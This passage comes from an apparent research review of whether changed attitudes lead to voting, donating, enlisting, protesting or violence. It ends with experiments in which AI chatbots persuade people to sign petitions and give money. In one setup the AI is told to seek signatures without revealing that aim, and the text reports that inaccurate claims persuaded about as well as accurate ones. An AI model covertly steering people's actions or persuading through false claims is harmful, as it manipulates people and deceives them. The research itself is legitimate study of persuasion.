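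A bigger concern for a persuader is who took part in the studies. McDermott and colleagues found only three studies whose participants started out, on average, with weak intentions. Most of the others strengthened the intentions of people who already meant to eat well or exercise. An organizer who wants to win over the ban's opponents and then get them to march can't assume the same figures apply.

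Nearly all of this evidence concerns health, which Conner and Norman consider a weakness of the field. They cite two broader reviews that found hardly any gap between attitude change and behavior change. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues pooled 702 experimental tests of messages tailored to what motivates the recipient. The effects, converted to d, were about 0.43 for attitudes, 0.39 for intentions and 0.37 for observed behavior, with similar results for health, environmental, charitable, political and consumer behavior. O'Keefe combined 317 studies of persuasive messages and also found effects of similar size on attitudes, intentions and behavior.

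These results are evidence against the claim that persuasion always changes behavior much less than attitudes. But the averages for attitudes and behavior may come from different experiments, and researchers who want to observe behavior may well choose something participants can do on the spot. If so, the gap could be small for signing a petition but still large for joining a march.

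## Do changed opinions change voting and spending?

Elections and payments leave records, so researchers can check whether people voted or how much they paid. Many of the health experiments relied on self-reports instead.

Suppose a canvasser argues for a ban on new coal mines at a thousand doors before a referendum, and the ban gains no votes. Perhaps nobody changed their mind, or perhaps fifty people did but stayed at home on polling day. Only the second case is an attitude–behavior gap. If nobody was persuaded, the canvasser needs a better argument. But if fifty people already agree, offering them a lift to the polling station would help more than a better argument.

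### Campaigns that change few minds

Research on election campaigns mostly shows a failure to change opinions in the first place. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 field experiments on American elections and added nine of their own. Typically, a campaign phoned, visited or wrote to a random set of voters, and researchers later asked those voters and a comparison group which candidate they supported. In general elections, contact during the last two months had an average effect of zero. Their best guess from the earlier experiments was that it won over about one voter in 800, which they treat as zero. The most optimistic figure they thought the evidence could support was one in 175.

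The organization behind the nine new studies raised support for its candidate by about 11 percentage points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, nearly three times the average effect in other primaries, so bad canvassing does not explain the result. In experiments measured during the last two months of the 2016 general election, its canvassing had almost no effect on voters' preferences (d = –0.005). Kalla and Broockman attribute the difference to party labels. Late in a general election, most voters know which candidate belongs to their party and have already heard the arguments, whereas the candidates in a primary all belong to the same party. Campaigns also persuaded voters on ballot measures, which carry no party label, so canvassing for a mining ban might work better than canvassing for a senator.

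Campaigns can also persuade people months before a general election, but the effect fades. Kalla and Broockman found four studies that tracked this effect. The figures below are effects on support for the candidate, in percentage points. Only those in the first column are statistically significant.

| Race and method | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured again later | Contact near the election |
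|---|---|---|---|
| State legislature, mail | 3.0 | –0.7 | 1.6 |
| Governor, television | 5.4 | –0.2 | 1.2 |
| Ohio Senate seat, canvassing | 5.9 | –0.2 | –0.8 |
| State legislature (special election), canvassing | 5.8 | 1.9 | Not tested |

A late-summer poll would have shown that the Ohio canvassers had gained about six points of support, all of which was gone by election day. Because the voters no longer held their new opinion, this wasn't an attitude–behavior gap, though it looks like one.

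Most of these experiments relied on surveys, so they mainly measured opinions rather than votes. In the experiments that randomized whole precincts and did not depend on surveys, the average effect on votes was –0.02 percentage points. Neither opinions nor votes changed, so there was no gap between them.

Campaigns occasionally change minds close to a general election. In Oregon in 2008, a pro-choice group surveyed voters and then wrote only to those who had said they were pro-choice. Many of them did not realize that their Republican senator wasn't consistently pro-choice. The letters corrected this mistake and moved their reported votes by about four percentage points. Kalla and Broockman warn that the result could be a fluke, and few campaigns could copy the method because most voters don't answer surveys.

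This evidence is limited because most of the experiments measured the effect of a single contact rather than a whole campaign, few tested television or online advertising, and none tested AI conversations about candidates or causes.

Turnout was easier to change. In North Carolina in 2016, the same organization's canvassers raised it by about two percentage points. Kalla and Broockman conclude that canvassers would have gained more votes by mobilizing supporters than by trying to persuade anyone. Letters reminding people that their voting record is public also raise turnout.

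### People who say they will vote

People's votes closely match their attitudes toward candidates, so a gap is more likely to open over whether they vote at all.

*Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, and Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased* (Rogers and Aida, 2013) compared what people told pollsters with official turnout records. It used 29,403 interviews from seven surveys: five before the 2008 presidential election, one before New Jersey's 2009 election and one before Wisconsin's 2011 recall elections. Many people who said they would vote did not, which Rogers and Aida call "flaking out". Many others "flaked in", voting after they had said they wouldn't. An earlier version of the paper reported that between 29% and 56% of people who predicted they wouldn't vote did vote.

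Flaking in is the stranger of the two errors, and Rogers and Aida suggest several reasons for it. A friend or a campaign may have got the person to vote after the interview. Some people may say they won't vote because they are fed up with politics or want to get off the phone. In the 2008 surveys, anyone who said they would not vote or put their chances at 50–50 avoided an interview of about 20 minutes. Others may be bad at predicting what they will do.

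Rogers and Aida found that people's voting history predicted turnout better than their own forecasts did. Even people's memory of whether they had voted in one past election predicted turnout as well as their forecasts. An experiment tested whether people had failed to consider their voting record when they made their forecasts, but bringing it to mind did not make the forecasts more accurate.

People predicted best when they expected to do what they had done before. Regular voters were usually right when they said they would vote, and infrequent voters were usually right when they said they wouldn't. Persuaders often want people to do something new, but an infrequent voter who hears the case for the ban and promises to turn out for it is making the less reliable kind of prediction. Black, younger and nonpartisan people were also more likely to say they would vote and then not vote, so the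 same number of promises yields fewer votes in those groups.

Rogers's *Unacquainted Callers Can Predict Which Citizens Will Vote* describes two studies, with 4,463 and 3,064 people, in which most of those who said they would vote did not. The callers who interviewed them could partly tell who would not. In the first study, self-predicted voters whom the callers rated as certain to vote were twice as likely to vote as those they rated unlikely to. The callers seem to have heard hesitation in people's voices, which suggests that some people who say they will vote only weakly intend to.

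Nobody in these studies tried to change an opinion, however, so they show only how well people's existing intentions predict turnout.

### What people say they would pay

Economists use the term hypothetical bias for a gap of this kind, in which people say they would pay more than they actually do. If a woman says she would give $27 to a legal fund against the mines but gives $20 when asked for the money, the ratio of the stated amount to the actual amount is 1.35.

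Later estimates of how much people overstate what they would pay are lower than the factor of two or three that economists widely believed. Across 83 comparisons from 28 studies that used the same method to ask for hypothetical and real payments, the median ratio of hypothetical to real was 1.35. Some people in some settings promised many times what they paid, which can make the average far higher than the median.

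Schmidt and Bijmolt (2019) pooled 77 studies of consumer goods and found that people's hypothetical offers were on average 21% higher than their offers when real money was at stake. The difference was greater for more expensive products, which fits the idea that the gap between attitudes and behavior widens as an act requires more sacrifice. It was also greater in studies that asked the same people for both amounts than in studies that compared separate groups.

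These ratios compare stated and real donations at one moment, but a persuader wants to know whether raising the first also raises the second. Suppose a leaflet raises the woman's stated donation by 10%, from $27 to $29.70. If she always overstates by the same proportion, her real donation also rises by 10%, from $20 to $22. But the leaflet might instead raise only the amount she says she will give. A ratio of 1.35 before the leaflet is compatible with either outcome.

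### From intentions to vaccinations

To separate changed opinions from changed behavior, researchers need a message that changes what people say and a record of what those people then do. Silvia Saccardo, Hengchen Dai and colleagues came close to this in 2024 with three randomized trials of text messages about COVID-19 boosters, covering 314,824 people. One trial tested messages that had raised vaccination rates in earlier field trials, another tested messages that had raised people's intentions in an online study, and the third tested messages that scientists and laypeople expected to work.

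Reminders worked again, as did wording that made the dose sound as if it already belonged to the recipient. Carnegie Mellon University's *Ownership Language in Text Reminders Yields Action* reports that the messages that had looked promising online or to experts did not work in the field. Medical Xpress (2024) quotes Saccardo as saying that surveys and self-reports provide valuable evidence but "may not always translate to complex real-world situations".

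The people who formed the intentions were not the people who received the texts, so this is not a clear case of changed intentions that led to no action. Someone in an online study reads the message because the study requires it, and may be seeing the argument for the first time. Someone who gets it by text may not read past the first line, and the people in these trials had already heard a great deal about COVID-19 vaccination. The messages may have raised their intentions without getting them to have the injection, or may not have raised their intentions at all. We cannot tell which from the vaccination records alone.

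Why the texts failed matters for the argument that persuasion gives little power over what people do. If people ignored the texts, a persuader who could hold their attention might still get them to act. The reason may not matter to someone choosing what to send, because in either case a message that does best in a survey can fail in practice.

### Survey choices that matched real votes

Other research has found that survey answers predict real choices well. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) draws on records from some Swiss municipalities that used to decide by popular vote whether to grant citizenship to individual immigrants. These records show how voters treated applicants with different characteristics.

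The researchers described hypothetical applicants to survey respondents and varied the same characteristics. Some respondents read a vignette, a short description of one person. Others took part in a conjoint experiment, in which profiles combine several characteristics at random so that researchers can estimate how much each one affects the choice. For example, if applicants from one country won 10 percentage points less support than otherwise similar applicants from another, the effect of origin would be 10 points.

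The survey experiments closely matched the effects in the real votes. Hainmueller and colleagues report that the most accurate design, which showed respondents two immigrants side by side, gave estimates that were on average within two percentage points of the real effects. Some other designs were less accurate. The survey took place years after the votes, so the comparison assumes that Swiss voters had not changed much in the meantime.

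The Swiss study measured something different from the turnout studies, which seem to conflict with it. Rogers and Aida asked whether people would vote, while the Swiss records show only how people voted once they had gone to the polls. The Swiss study also measured differences between applicants. If respondents exaggerated their openness to every applicant by 10 percentage points, the effect of an applicant's origin would stay the same.

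This is encouraging for a persuader, because information about applicants changed real votes by about as much as it changed respondents' stated choices. But voters weighed that information using the views they already held. The study did not test whether arguments could change those views and, in turn, their votes.

### Laboratory and field

In *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, Coppock and Green (2015) asked more broadly whether a treatment that works in a laboratory also works outside it. They kept 12 pairs of experiments from about 80 papers, and each pair tested the same idea in both settings. One pair tested how wages and monitoring affect bribe-taking among Canadian students and among temporary workers in Burkina Faso. Another compared hypothetical donations by laboratory participants with real donations.

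Treatments with larger effects in the laboratory generally had larger effects in the field, with a rank correlation of 0.73. A rank correlation compares only the order of the effects, so it would be 1 if the treatments ranked the same in both settings, even if every effect were half as large in the field. Coppock and Green also estimated how strongly the sizes of the effects would correlate without sampling error. *Errata On Coppock and Green (2015)* lowers that estimate from 0.80 to 0.73 and leaves the rank correlation unchanged.

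The agreement between laboratory and field results may be weaker than it looks. One study of newspapers measured 17 outcomes, and including all of them instead of one reduces the rank correlation to 0.56. The laboratory groups were small, with a median of about 40 people each. Researchers may also be more likely to publish a pair of experiments whose results agree, or one whose results clash dramatically. In nine of the 12 field experiments, the researchers measured the outcome immediately, so effects had little time to fade as they did in the election studies.

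Most of the laboratory outcomes were also behaviors, such as solving mazes or contributing money, and only a few were opinions or hypothetical choices. The review is therefore better evidence that behavior in one setting predicts behavior in another than that changed opinions change behavior.

A larger comparison in psychology had a similar result. According to The Psychologist, Gregory Mitchell collected 217 comparisons of laboratory and field results from 82 meta-analyses and found a correlation of 0.71. But effect sizes often differed greatly between the laboratory and the field, so laboratory studies may be better at showing which of two messages works better than how many people will act on either.

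### When stated choices track real ones

Stated choices seem to match real ones best when the survey poses the same choice that people later face, in line with the principle of compatibility, and when acting takes about as little effort as answering. The Swiss votes met both conditions, since marking a ballot for an applicant is hardly more work than picking the same applicant in a survey. Getting a booster, by contrast, requires a trip and can leave people with a sore arm.

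People are also more likely to do what they say they will if little happens in between. The Ohio voters had weeks to hear the other side and fall back on their party loyalties, while someone who decides on the doorstep and signs immediately does not.

A survey that overstates how many people will act can still correctly show which message or candidate they prefer. But no survey format works best for everything. In the 28 studies of hypothetical bias, asking people to choose between options rather than name a sum reduced the bias, but Schmidt and Bijmolt found that methods that infer a price from people's choices overstated it by more than asking directly did. The side-by-side design that did so well on Swiss votes might therefore predict poorly how much people will pay.

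If the organizers of the march against the mines ask regular marchers which of two Saturdays suits them better, they can probably tell which date will draw more of them. But if they ask newly persuaded people whether they will come to their first march in three months, the answers probably won't predict turnout well.

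## Do changed opinions lead to enlistment, protest or violence?

The gap between attitudes and behavior should be especially wide for enlistment and political violence. Enlisting takes years and can end in death, and political violence can end in prison, while voting usually takes about an hour and people can donate as little as they like. Few people enlist or commit political violence, whatever they say in surveys, but many of those who do had said they wouldn't.

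### Recruits who had said no

*Validity and Usefulness of Enlistment Intention Information* (Orvis, Gahart and Ludwig, 1992), a study by the American research organization RAND, compared what 33,809 young men said about joining the US military with whether they later joined. In military surveys between 1976 and 1980, interviewers asked the men what they planned to do in the next few years and how likely they were to serve. The researchers then followed their enlistment records until March 1984.

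| What the man said | Share of all men | Took the military's written test | Enlisted | Share of all recruits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected to serve, and named the military among his plans | 5% | 55% | 37% | 18% |
| Expected to serve, but did not name it | 23% | 28% | 15% | 36% |
| Did not expect to serve, or did not know | 72% | 12% | 6% | 46% |

Men who named the military among their plans were six times as likely to enlist as men who said they would not serve or didn't know. Yet 63% of the men who named the military never enlisted, and nearly half of all recruits came from those who had said no or didn't know. Only 6% of that group enlisted, but it was so large that it supplied more recruits than the men who had named the military.

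At least 18% of the men with firm plans tried to join, taking the written test but not enlisting. Many applicants drop out between that test and the physical examination. Others found better alternatives. When jobs became easier to find in the late 1970s, enlistment fell markedly among men who had left high school and said they would "definitely" serve. The researchers followed everyone for at least three and a half years, so a recruit who had once said no may have become keen to serve by the time he enlisted.

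The men's stated intentions still helped predict who enlisted after Orvis and colleagues accounted for differences in age, schooling, work, region and contact with recruiters. The researchers estimated that the enlistment rate was 24 percentage points higher among men with firm plans to serve than among men who expected not to serve. It was only five points higher among men who expected to serve but didn't name the military among their plans. Recruits who had started with firm plans were also less likely to leave the service early.

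Orvis and colleagues examined whether enlistment rises when more people expect to join the military. They compared 16 regions of the United States over several years, counting only high school graduates with good scores on the military's aptitude test. Doubling the share who expected to join a given service, an increase of about 10 percentage points, was associated with only 3–5% more enlistments. The researchers caution that the true effect may be larger, since they had few interviews in some regions.

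The figures for individual men give a similar result. If a campaign moved a tenth of all young men from "no" to a vague "yes", and each became five percentage points more likely to enlist, the enlistment rate would rise by half a point from just under 10%, giving about 5% more recruits. If the same men formed firm plans instead, and each became 24 points more likely to enlist, there would be about 25% more recruits. Both calculations assume that men whose intentions changed would enlist at the same rate as men who had held those intentions all along, which only an experiment could check.

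### Advertisements and recruiters

In a year-long controlled experiment, the Navy varied the number of recruiters and the amount of advertising (Carroll and colleagues, *The Navy Enlistment Marketing Experiment*, 1985). The number of recruiters significantly affected enlistment, but only some kinds of advertising worked. Unemployment also had a major effect. The Navy's efforts increased the total number of people joining the military, rather than merely taking recruits from the Army.

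The National Academies' *Determining Optimal Levels of Advertising and Recruiting Resources* reviews later estimates from statistical models of enlistment. On average, a military service that employed 10% more recruiters got about 5.5% more well-qualified recruits. In one study of the Navy, doubling the advertising budget raised the number of well-qualified recruits by about 5%.

Advertising looks better when we consider its cost. *Is Military Advertising Effective?*, a RAND study, estimates what one more recruit would have cost the military between 1993 and 1997: about $15,600 through hiring recruiters, about $26,000 through advertising and more than $70,000 through higher pay. With twice the advertising budget, one more recruit through advertising might have cost less than $6,000, because advertisements seem to do little until people see enough of them. These estimates depend heavily on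 the models. One researcher who reanalyzed a 1984 advertising test found modest benefits that the original analysis had not found.

Recruiters do things an advertisement can't, such as seeking out a young man who would never have walked into a recruiting office and handling his application. They also persuade people, so their success isn't evidence that persuasion fails. Recruiters need time to become good at the job. Samuelson, Kraus and colleagues (2006), in *Productivity Effects of Changes in the Size of the Enlisted Recruiter Force*, found that Navy recruiters took about four months to reach a steady rate of one new contract a month and did best after 12 to 18 months in the job.

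Whether recruiters start with people who favor joining may not matter much. In *Relationship of Enlistment Intention and Market Survey Information to Enlistment*, Orvis and Gahart (1985) found that similar factors seemed to motivate enlistment among men who had said they intended to enlist and men who had said they did not. They suggested that recruiters could approach both groups the same way.

The attacks of September 11, 2001 changed the mood of the whole country at once, but they are an imperfect test of whether patriotic feeling leads people to enlist. According to CNA's *Trends in Propensity*, the share of male high school seniors who said they would definitely serve had stayed at about 10% from 1976 through 2001. Samuelson and colleagues describe the patriotism that followed the attacks as a welcome change for Navy recruiting after several difficult years. But the Navy had also enlarged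 its recruiter force by about half, from 3,226 in 1994 to 4,921 in fiscal year 2001, so an increase in enlistment after the attacks could owe as much to the extra recruiters as to patriotism.

### From sympathizer to demonstrator

Most people who support a cause never attend a demonstration for it. In 1987, the Dutch researchers Klandermans and Oegema used a mass demonstration by their country's peace movement to work out where organizers lose people. A person may stay away for any of four reasons:

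- She does not sympathize with the movement.
- She sympathizes, but nobody tries to get her to come.
- Somebody asks her, but she does not want to go.
- She wants to go, but something stops her.

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 700 sympathize with the march against the mines. The organizers reach half of them, a fifth of those 350 people want to go, and half of those 70 get there. After the losses at each step, the march draws 35 people, or 5% of its sympathizers.

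Only 35 people in this example want to march but don't. Another 350 never heard from the organizers, so they did not decide against going or break a promise. A survey that compared support for the ban with attendance would count both groups in the attitude–behavior gap.

The organizers can increase attendance at any of the four steps. If they persuade another 100 people to support the ban, and the shares at the later steps stay the same, they gain five marchers. If they instead reach all 700 existing sympathizers, they gain 35. Providing enough buses and babysitters for everyone who wants to come would also add 35. In practice, the gain from reaching more people would probably be smaller, because organizers tend to contact the keenest supporters first.

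Organizations make it easier to reach people, since a union or a church can contact all its members at once. In *Mesomobilization Contexts*, Gerhards and Rucht studied two protest campaigns in West Germany that brought together many groups with different concerns. The organizers used broad themes that each group could connect to its own cause. Because the groups already had members, the organizers didn't have to recruit strangers one by one.

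### Who went to Mississippi

In the summer of 1964, civil rights organizations brought volunteers to Mississippi, mostly white students from outside the state, to register Black voters and teach in temporary schools. Within ten days, attackers had murdered three civil rights workers. According to an account published by the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict, hundreds of people endured bombings, beatings and arrests that summer.

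The sociologist Doug McAdam later examined the application forms for this project, known as Freedom Summer. In a 1986 article, he compared 720 applicants who took part with 241 who withdrew. Those who took part belonged to more organizations and had been more active in civil rights before. They also had more and stronger ties to other participants.

About three-quarters of these applicants went, which is a high share for something so dangerous. By comparison, only about half of the people who intend to exercise do so. But applying took some effort, so McAdam's comparison probably excluded most people with only a passing interest in civil rights.

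This also limits what we can learn about attitudes from his results. All 961 people had cared enough to apply, so their opinions about civil rights probably varied much less than opinions across the whole country. If nearly all of them held similar attitudes, attitudes could hardly explain who withdrew. Attitudes may still have strongly influenced who applied. In McAdam's own account, strong beliefs dispose people to take part, and earlier activism and personal ties encourage them to act on those beliefs.

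Friends who are also going could help a volunteer follow through by keeping her company on the journey and noticing if she drops out. But the applicants' friendships were not random. Someone deeply committed to civil rights is likely to join organizations and meet other activists there, so her commitment might explain both her friendships and her decision to go.

Someone recruiting for a dangerous task would probably do better to look for committed people whose friends are already involved, if there are any, than to convince strangers.

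### Radical opinions and violence

In *Understanding Political Radicalization* (2017), the psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko argue that adopting extreme opinions and taking extreme action are different processes, and they represent each with a pyramid. The opinion pyramid ranks people by how extreme their ideas are. The action pyramid starts with people who do nothing and rises through legal activism to political violence and terrorism.

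The model is based on the observation that 99% of people with radical ideas never take radical action, according to a summary by START, a terrorism research center at the University of Maryland. Many others act first and adopt the ideas later. For example, some join a militant group because of a personal grievance or because they love someone in it.

Polls suggest that far more people hold radical opinions than act on them. *Tracking Radical Opinions in Polls of U.S. Muslims* (Fajmonová, Moskalenko and McCauley, 2017) examined five polls taken between 2007 and 2016. Between 5% and 10% of respondents said that suicide bombing of civilians in defense of Islam could be justified. In a community of a million adults, that would be 50,000 to 100,000 people. If only 1% of them turned to violence, there would be 500 to 1,000 attackers, so the true share is probably far below 1%.

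Moskalenko and McCauley (2021), in *QAnon*, point out that millions of Americans shared the beliefs of QAnon, a conspiracy theory that spread through social media, and argue that the threat of radical action from them was relatively small. QAnon followers were among the rioters who broke into the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, and some commentators compared the movement with ISIS. The believers who went to the Capitol had a date, a place and a crowd to join, which most people who read about a conspiracy at home don't have.

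The Campbell paradigm would explain the same facts with a single scale, on which endorsing violence to a pollster is very easy and committing it is very hard. McCauley and Moskalenko's strongest evidence against this is that some people join a militant group before they believe in its cause. The paradigm also assigns each act a single difficulty, which fits poorly with cases where violence has become easier for a man because his brother is already a member.

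Radical opinions could still be a strong cause of political violence despite the 99% figure, because such violence is so rare that even a strong cause would leave most people peaceful. Suppose one in 1,000 people with radical opinions became violent, compared with one in 100,000 of everyone else. People with radical opinions would then be 100 times as likely to become violent, even though 99.9% of them never did. To know how much the opinions matter, we would need the rate of violence among people without them, and we would have to rule out other differences between the two groups.

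Whether people act may also depend on whether they think others would approve. In *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism* (2026), McCauley and Moskalenko stress group dynamics and call for more attention to what people believe the wider public thinks. They argue that this perception can encourage or discourage violence. Even if a man's opinion of the cause stays the same, he may be less hesitant to attack if he expects his neighbors to call him a hero than if he expects them to be horrified.

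### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

The 1994 genocide in Rwanda is the best-known case in which researchers have tried to measure how much violence propaganda caused. A popular radio station, RTLM, encouraged listeners to attack the Tutsi minority. In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott estimated that its broadcasts led about 51,000 people to take part in the violence, roughly a tenth of all participants.

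His method relied on Rwanda's hills, which block radio signals. Two nearby villages might differ in how well they received RTLM because a ridge stood between one of them and the transmitter. If the villages were otherwise alike, a difference in participation would be due to the broadcasts. He measured participation by the number of people local courts later prosecuted for it.

The broadcasts seem to have spread violence beyond the people who heard them. Yanagizawa-Drott estimated that their effects on militia killings in neighboring villages were larger than their direct effects in villages with reception. This makes sense if militia members recruited one another across village boundaries. A count of listeners who changed their minds could therefore badly understate a broadcast's effect.

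The political scientist Scott Straus had been more skeptical of the station's influence in 2007. For *What Is the Relationship between Hate Radio and Violence?*, he examined who could hear RTLM, what it broadcast and when, and interviewed perpetrators. He concluded that the station was not a primary cause of the genocide and that its broadcasts mattered only in combination with the wider violence. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, since attributing one-tenth of participation to the station still leaves most of it to other causes.

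The estimate also has weaknesses. It relies on whether villages could receive the station rather than whether people listened, and courts may have prosecuted a larger share of the guilty in some villages than in others. If a ridge that blocked the signal also cut a village off from roads or officials, the effects of that isolation could be mistaken for effects of the radio, although Yanagizawa-Drott accounted for many differences in geography.

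Nobody measured what listeners thought before and after RTLM's broadcasts, so we can't tell whether those who joined the killing had changed their opinions. RTLM may have made some people hate Tutsi more. It also let listeners know that powerful people wanted the killing and that others were taking part, which could have led a man to join in even if he hated Tutsi no more than before. Some probably joined because they feared what would happen if they refused.

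Soldiers, officials and militias were already organizing the killing, so a willing listener could join a nearby group whose leaders told him what to do, and the government would not punish him. Yanagizawa-Drott's figure is an estimate of what the radio added under those conditions. The same broadcasts might have led to far less violence in a country whose police were arresting the killers.

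## Does AI persuasion change what people do?

Unlike the studies of RTLM, experiments in which an AI talks to volunteers can record both opinions and actions. Several teams have found that a conversation of ten minutes or less gets noticeably more people to sign a petition, give away a small bonus or pick a particular book. In the largest experiments, the conversations changed petition signing more than attitudes, the reverse of the usual gap. But all of these acts took little effort or money, and when one team offered people a second chance to donate months later, it could no longer detect any effect.

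### A chat, then a petition

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom. Some took part more than once, giving 17,950 responses in total. Each participant rated a real petition and the organization behind it on seven-point scales, then chatted by text with an AI for about seven minutes. The petitions covered subjects such as nuclear war, facial recognition and the treatment of mother pigs. For most participants, the researchers had told the AI to get them to sign the petition without revealing that aim. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners.

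Everyone then had the chance to sign. To count as a signer, a participant had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, agree to receive the organization's emails and click the button. In the first experiment, participants could also donate part of a bonus of 50p to £4, and click the screen up to 100 times to earn the organization 3p per click. At the end, they could redirect the money to GiveWell, which evaluates charities.

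The table shows how much higher each result was after a persuasive conversation than after a neutral one.

| Outcome | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | 12.8 pp | 19.7 pp |
| Chose this organization over another charity | 11.3 pp | 6.1 pp |
| Share of the bonus donated | 4.9 pp | Not tested |
| Clicks, out of 100 | 2.3 clicks | Not tested |
| Support for the petition (d) | 0.07 to 0.20, depending on the AI's instructions | 0.15 |

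The second experiment produced about one extra signature for every five conversations. It used some newer AI models, some different petitions and several new strategies. The new strategies can't explain the whole improvement, because one set of instructions used in both experiments raised signing by 12 percentage points in the first and 16 in the second.

The effect on clicking was much weaker than the effect on signing. It depended partly on a single petition, about child poverty, and was not statistically significant without it. This fits the idea that persuasion changes demanding behavior less than easy behavior, although an increase of 2.3 clicks is hard to compare with a 12.8 percentage point increase in signing.

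The bell-curve model from the discussion of health experiments makes signing and support easier to compare. A rise of 19.7 percentage points in signing means that readiness to sign rose by a d of at least 0.50, whatever share of people would have signed anyway. Support for the petition rose by only 0.15. In the first experiment, readiness rose by at least 0.32 and support by at most 0.20.

Ordinary reasons might explain why the AI changed what people did more than what they thought. Someone can support a petition without wanting to sign it, and the AI argued for signing. The control group had just been talking about an unrelated topic, such as sweeteners, when the petition appeared, so part of the effect may come simply from hearing about the petition and being asked to sign it. A third group that only read a leaflet would have helped separate these explanations.

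### What moved attitudes did not move signatures

The researchers also compared 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment (five AI models, each with three kinds of instructions) and eight persuasion strategies in the second. The correlation between a version's effect on support and its effect on signing was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. If people signed because the AI had changed their minds, the versions that raised support most should also have raised signing most.

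Giving people facts about the issue worked well for raising support, but not especially well for raising signing. In the first experiment, an AI told to supply facts raised support by 0.20, compared with 0.07 for an AI given instructions drawn at random from a pool of 200, yet the two raised signing about equally, by 12 and 13 percentage points. In the second experiment, the factual strategy was among the best at raising support but the worst at raising signing, which it increased by 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of growing commitments raised it by 20.6. Signing rose most, by 23.7 points, when the AI was free to mix all the strategies.

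The correlations alone are weak evidence, since one compares 15 versions of a conversation and the other eight, rather than thousands of individuals. By a standard calculation, a correlation of 0.05 across 15 versions is compatible with a true value from about –0.5 to 0.5. For 0.18 across eight versions, the range is about –0.6 to 0.8. The abstract's wording, "no evidence of a correlation", is fair, but describing the two kinds of change as "uncorrelated" in a heading overstates the finding.

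The effects on signing also varied little between strategies. In the second experiment, they ranged only from 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points, while the effects on support ranged from 0.02 to 0.25. A correlation between two measures is hard to detect when one of them hardly varies. Still, the strategies' effects on signing differed by more than chance would easily explain, so there was some variation that could have correlated with the effects on support.

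Two other comparisons provide better evidence. In the second experiment, signing rates differed by about four percentage points between the roughly 1,000 people who received the factual strategy and the roughly 7,000 who received one of the others. Those groups are large enough to take the difference seriously. Participants also reported how much they had learned. Across the 15 versions in the first experiment, learning correlated with the effect on support at 0.87 and with the effect on signing at –0.15. Even with so few versions, chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. So facts about an issue probably change minds without producing extra signatures.

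A person's attitude may still have a bearing on what she does. Suppose every strategy gets a fifth of people to sign a petition, and most of those who sign came to see it more favorably as they talked. Attitudes and signing would then be closely linked among individuals, even though no strategy produced more signatures than another.

A smaller study, *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), suggests that finding a message persuasive is linked to acting on it. People read six short charity appeals and divided a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Appeals rated as more persuasive tended to receive more money, with rank correlations of 0.34 and 0.38 in two experiments. However, one rating question asked whether the appeal made the reader want to donate, so the ratings partly measured a desire to donate, which is already close to donating.

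### People who already agreed

In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues split participants by their views before the conversation with the AI. The conversation increased support mainly among people who did not already back the petition, but it increased signing mainly among people who did.

This resembles the election studies, in which canvassers raised turnout but seldom changed anyone's vote. It may also explain why facts did so little to get people to sign. A doubter who moves from two to four on the seven-point scale raises average support but is still unlikely to sign, while a supporter at six may need only a little encouragement.

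The researchers conclude that changing minds and prompting action work through different mechanisms. The Campbell paradigm could explain the same split with a single scale, because supporters start closer to the point where they would sign. But it would not explain why signing changed so much more than support. The conversations probably also made signing seem easier or more expected.

These results count against the premise that persuasion mainly moves attitudes. An AI does not need to change people's minds to get those who already agree to do something easy. But the petitions asked for things that many people already support, such as protecting trees and reducing child poverty. An AI whose aim hardly anyone shares probably couldn't rely on existing agreement.

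### Against professional canvassers

A neutral chat is a weak comparison for a persuasive AI. A second paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with people who persuade professionally or competitively.

Three of the four experiments measured attitudes toward British policies. Compared with a neutral chat, elite debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, professional canvassers by 6.9 and ordinary members of the public by 4.7. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did, 5.9 more than the canvassers and 8.2 more than the public.

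The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It answered almost at once, with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Opinions moved further when a persuader made a larger number of checkable claims, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

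In the petition experiments, facts had changed people's attitudes but not whether they signed, so this advantage might have disappeared when people had to act. The fourth experiment tested this with donations. The researchers hired 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity Save the Children from 2016 to 2023, and paid them £140 an hour plus prizes for the best performers. Participants chatted by text with either a canvasser or the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, while a control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject. All participants then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children.

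People who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 percentage points (about 21p) more of the bonus than the control group. That was more than three times the increase among people who had talked to a canvasser, who gave 6.6 points more than the control group.

The share of people who gave was six percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. The difference in how much donors gave was larger, at 12.9 percentage points of the bonus. Part of the AI's advantage may therefore have come from people who would have given something anyway.

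The AI in this experiment also used facts, but they were about what a donation achieves. In the petition experiments, the strategy that was least effective at getting people to sign used facts about the issue. The principle of compatibility would predict this difference, because "your pound will buy this" is about the act of giving, while "many children are poor" is about the charitable cause.

The contest suited the AI in some ways because the canvassers had to type and could not paste in prepared answers. Canvassers who could speak to people, or who already knew them, might have done better. The result applies to text conversations with strangers, which are also how an AI could most easily reach many people.

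### Months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants. Those who had discussed policies rated the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. Those in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversations and again decided how much to donate.

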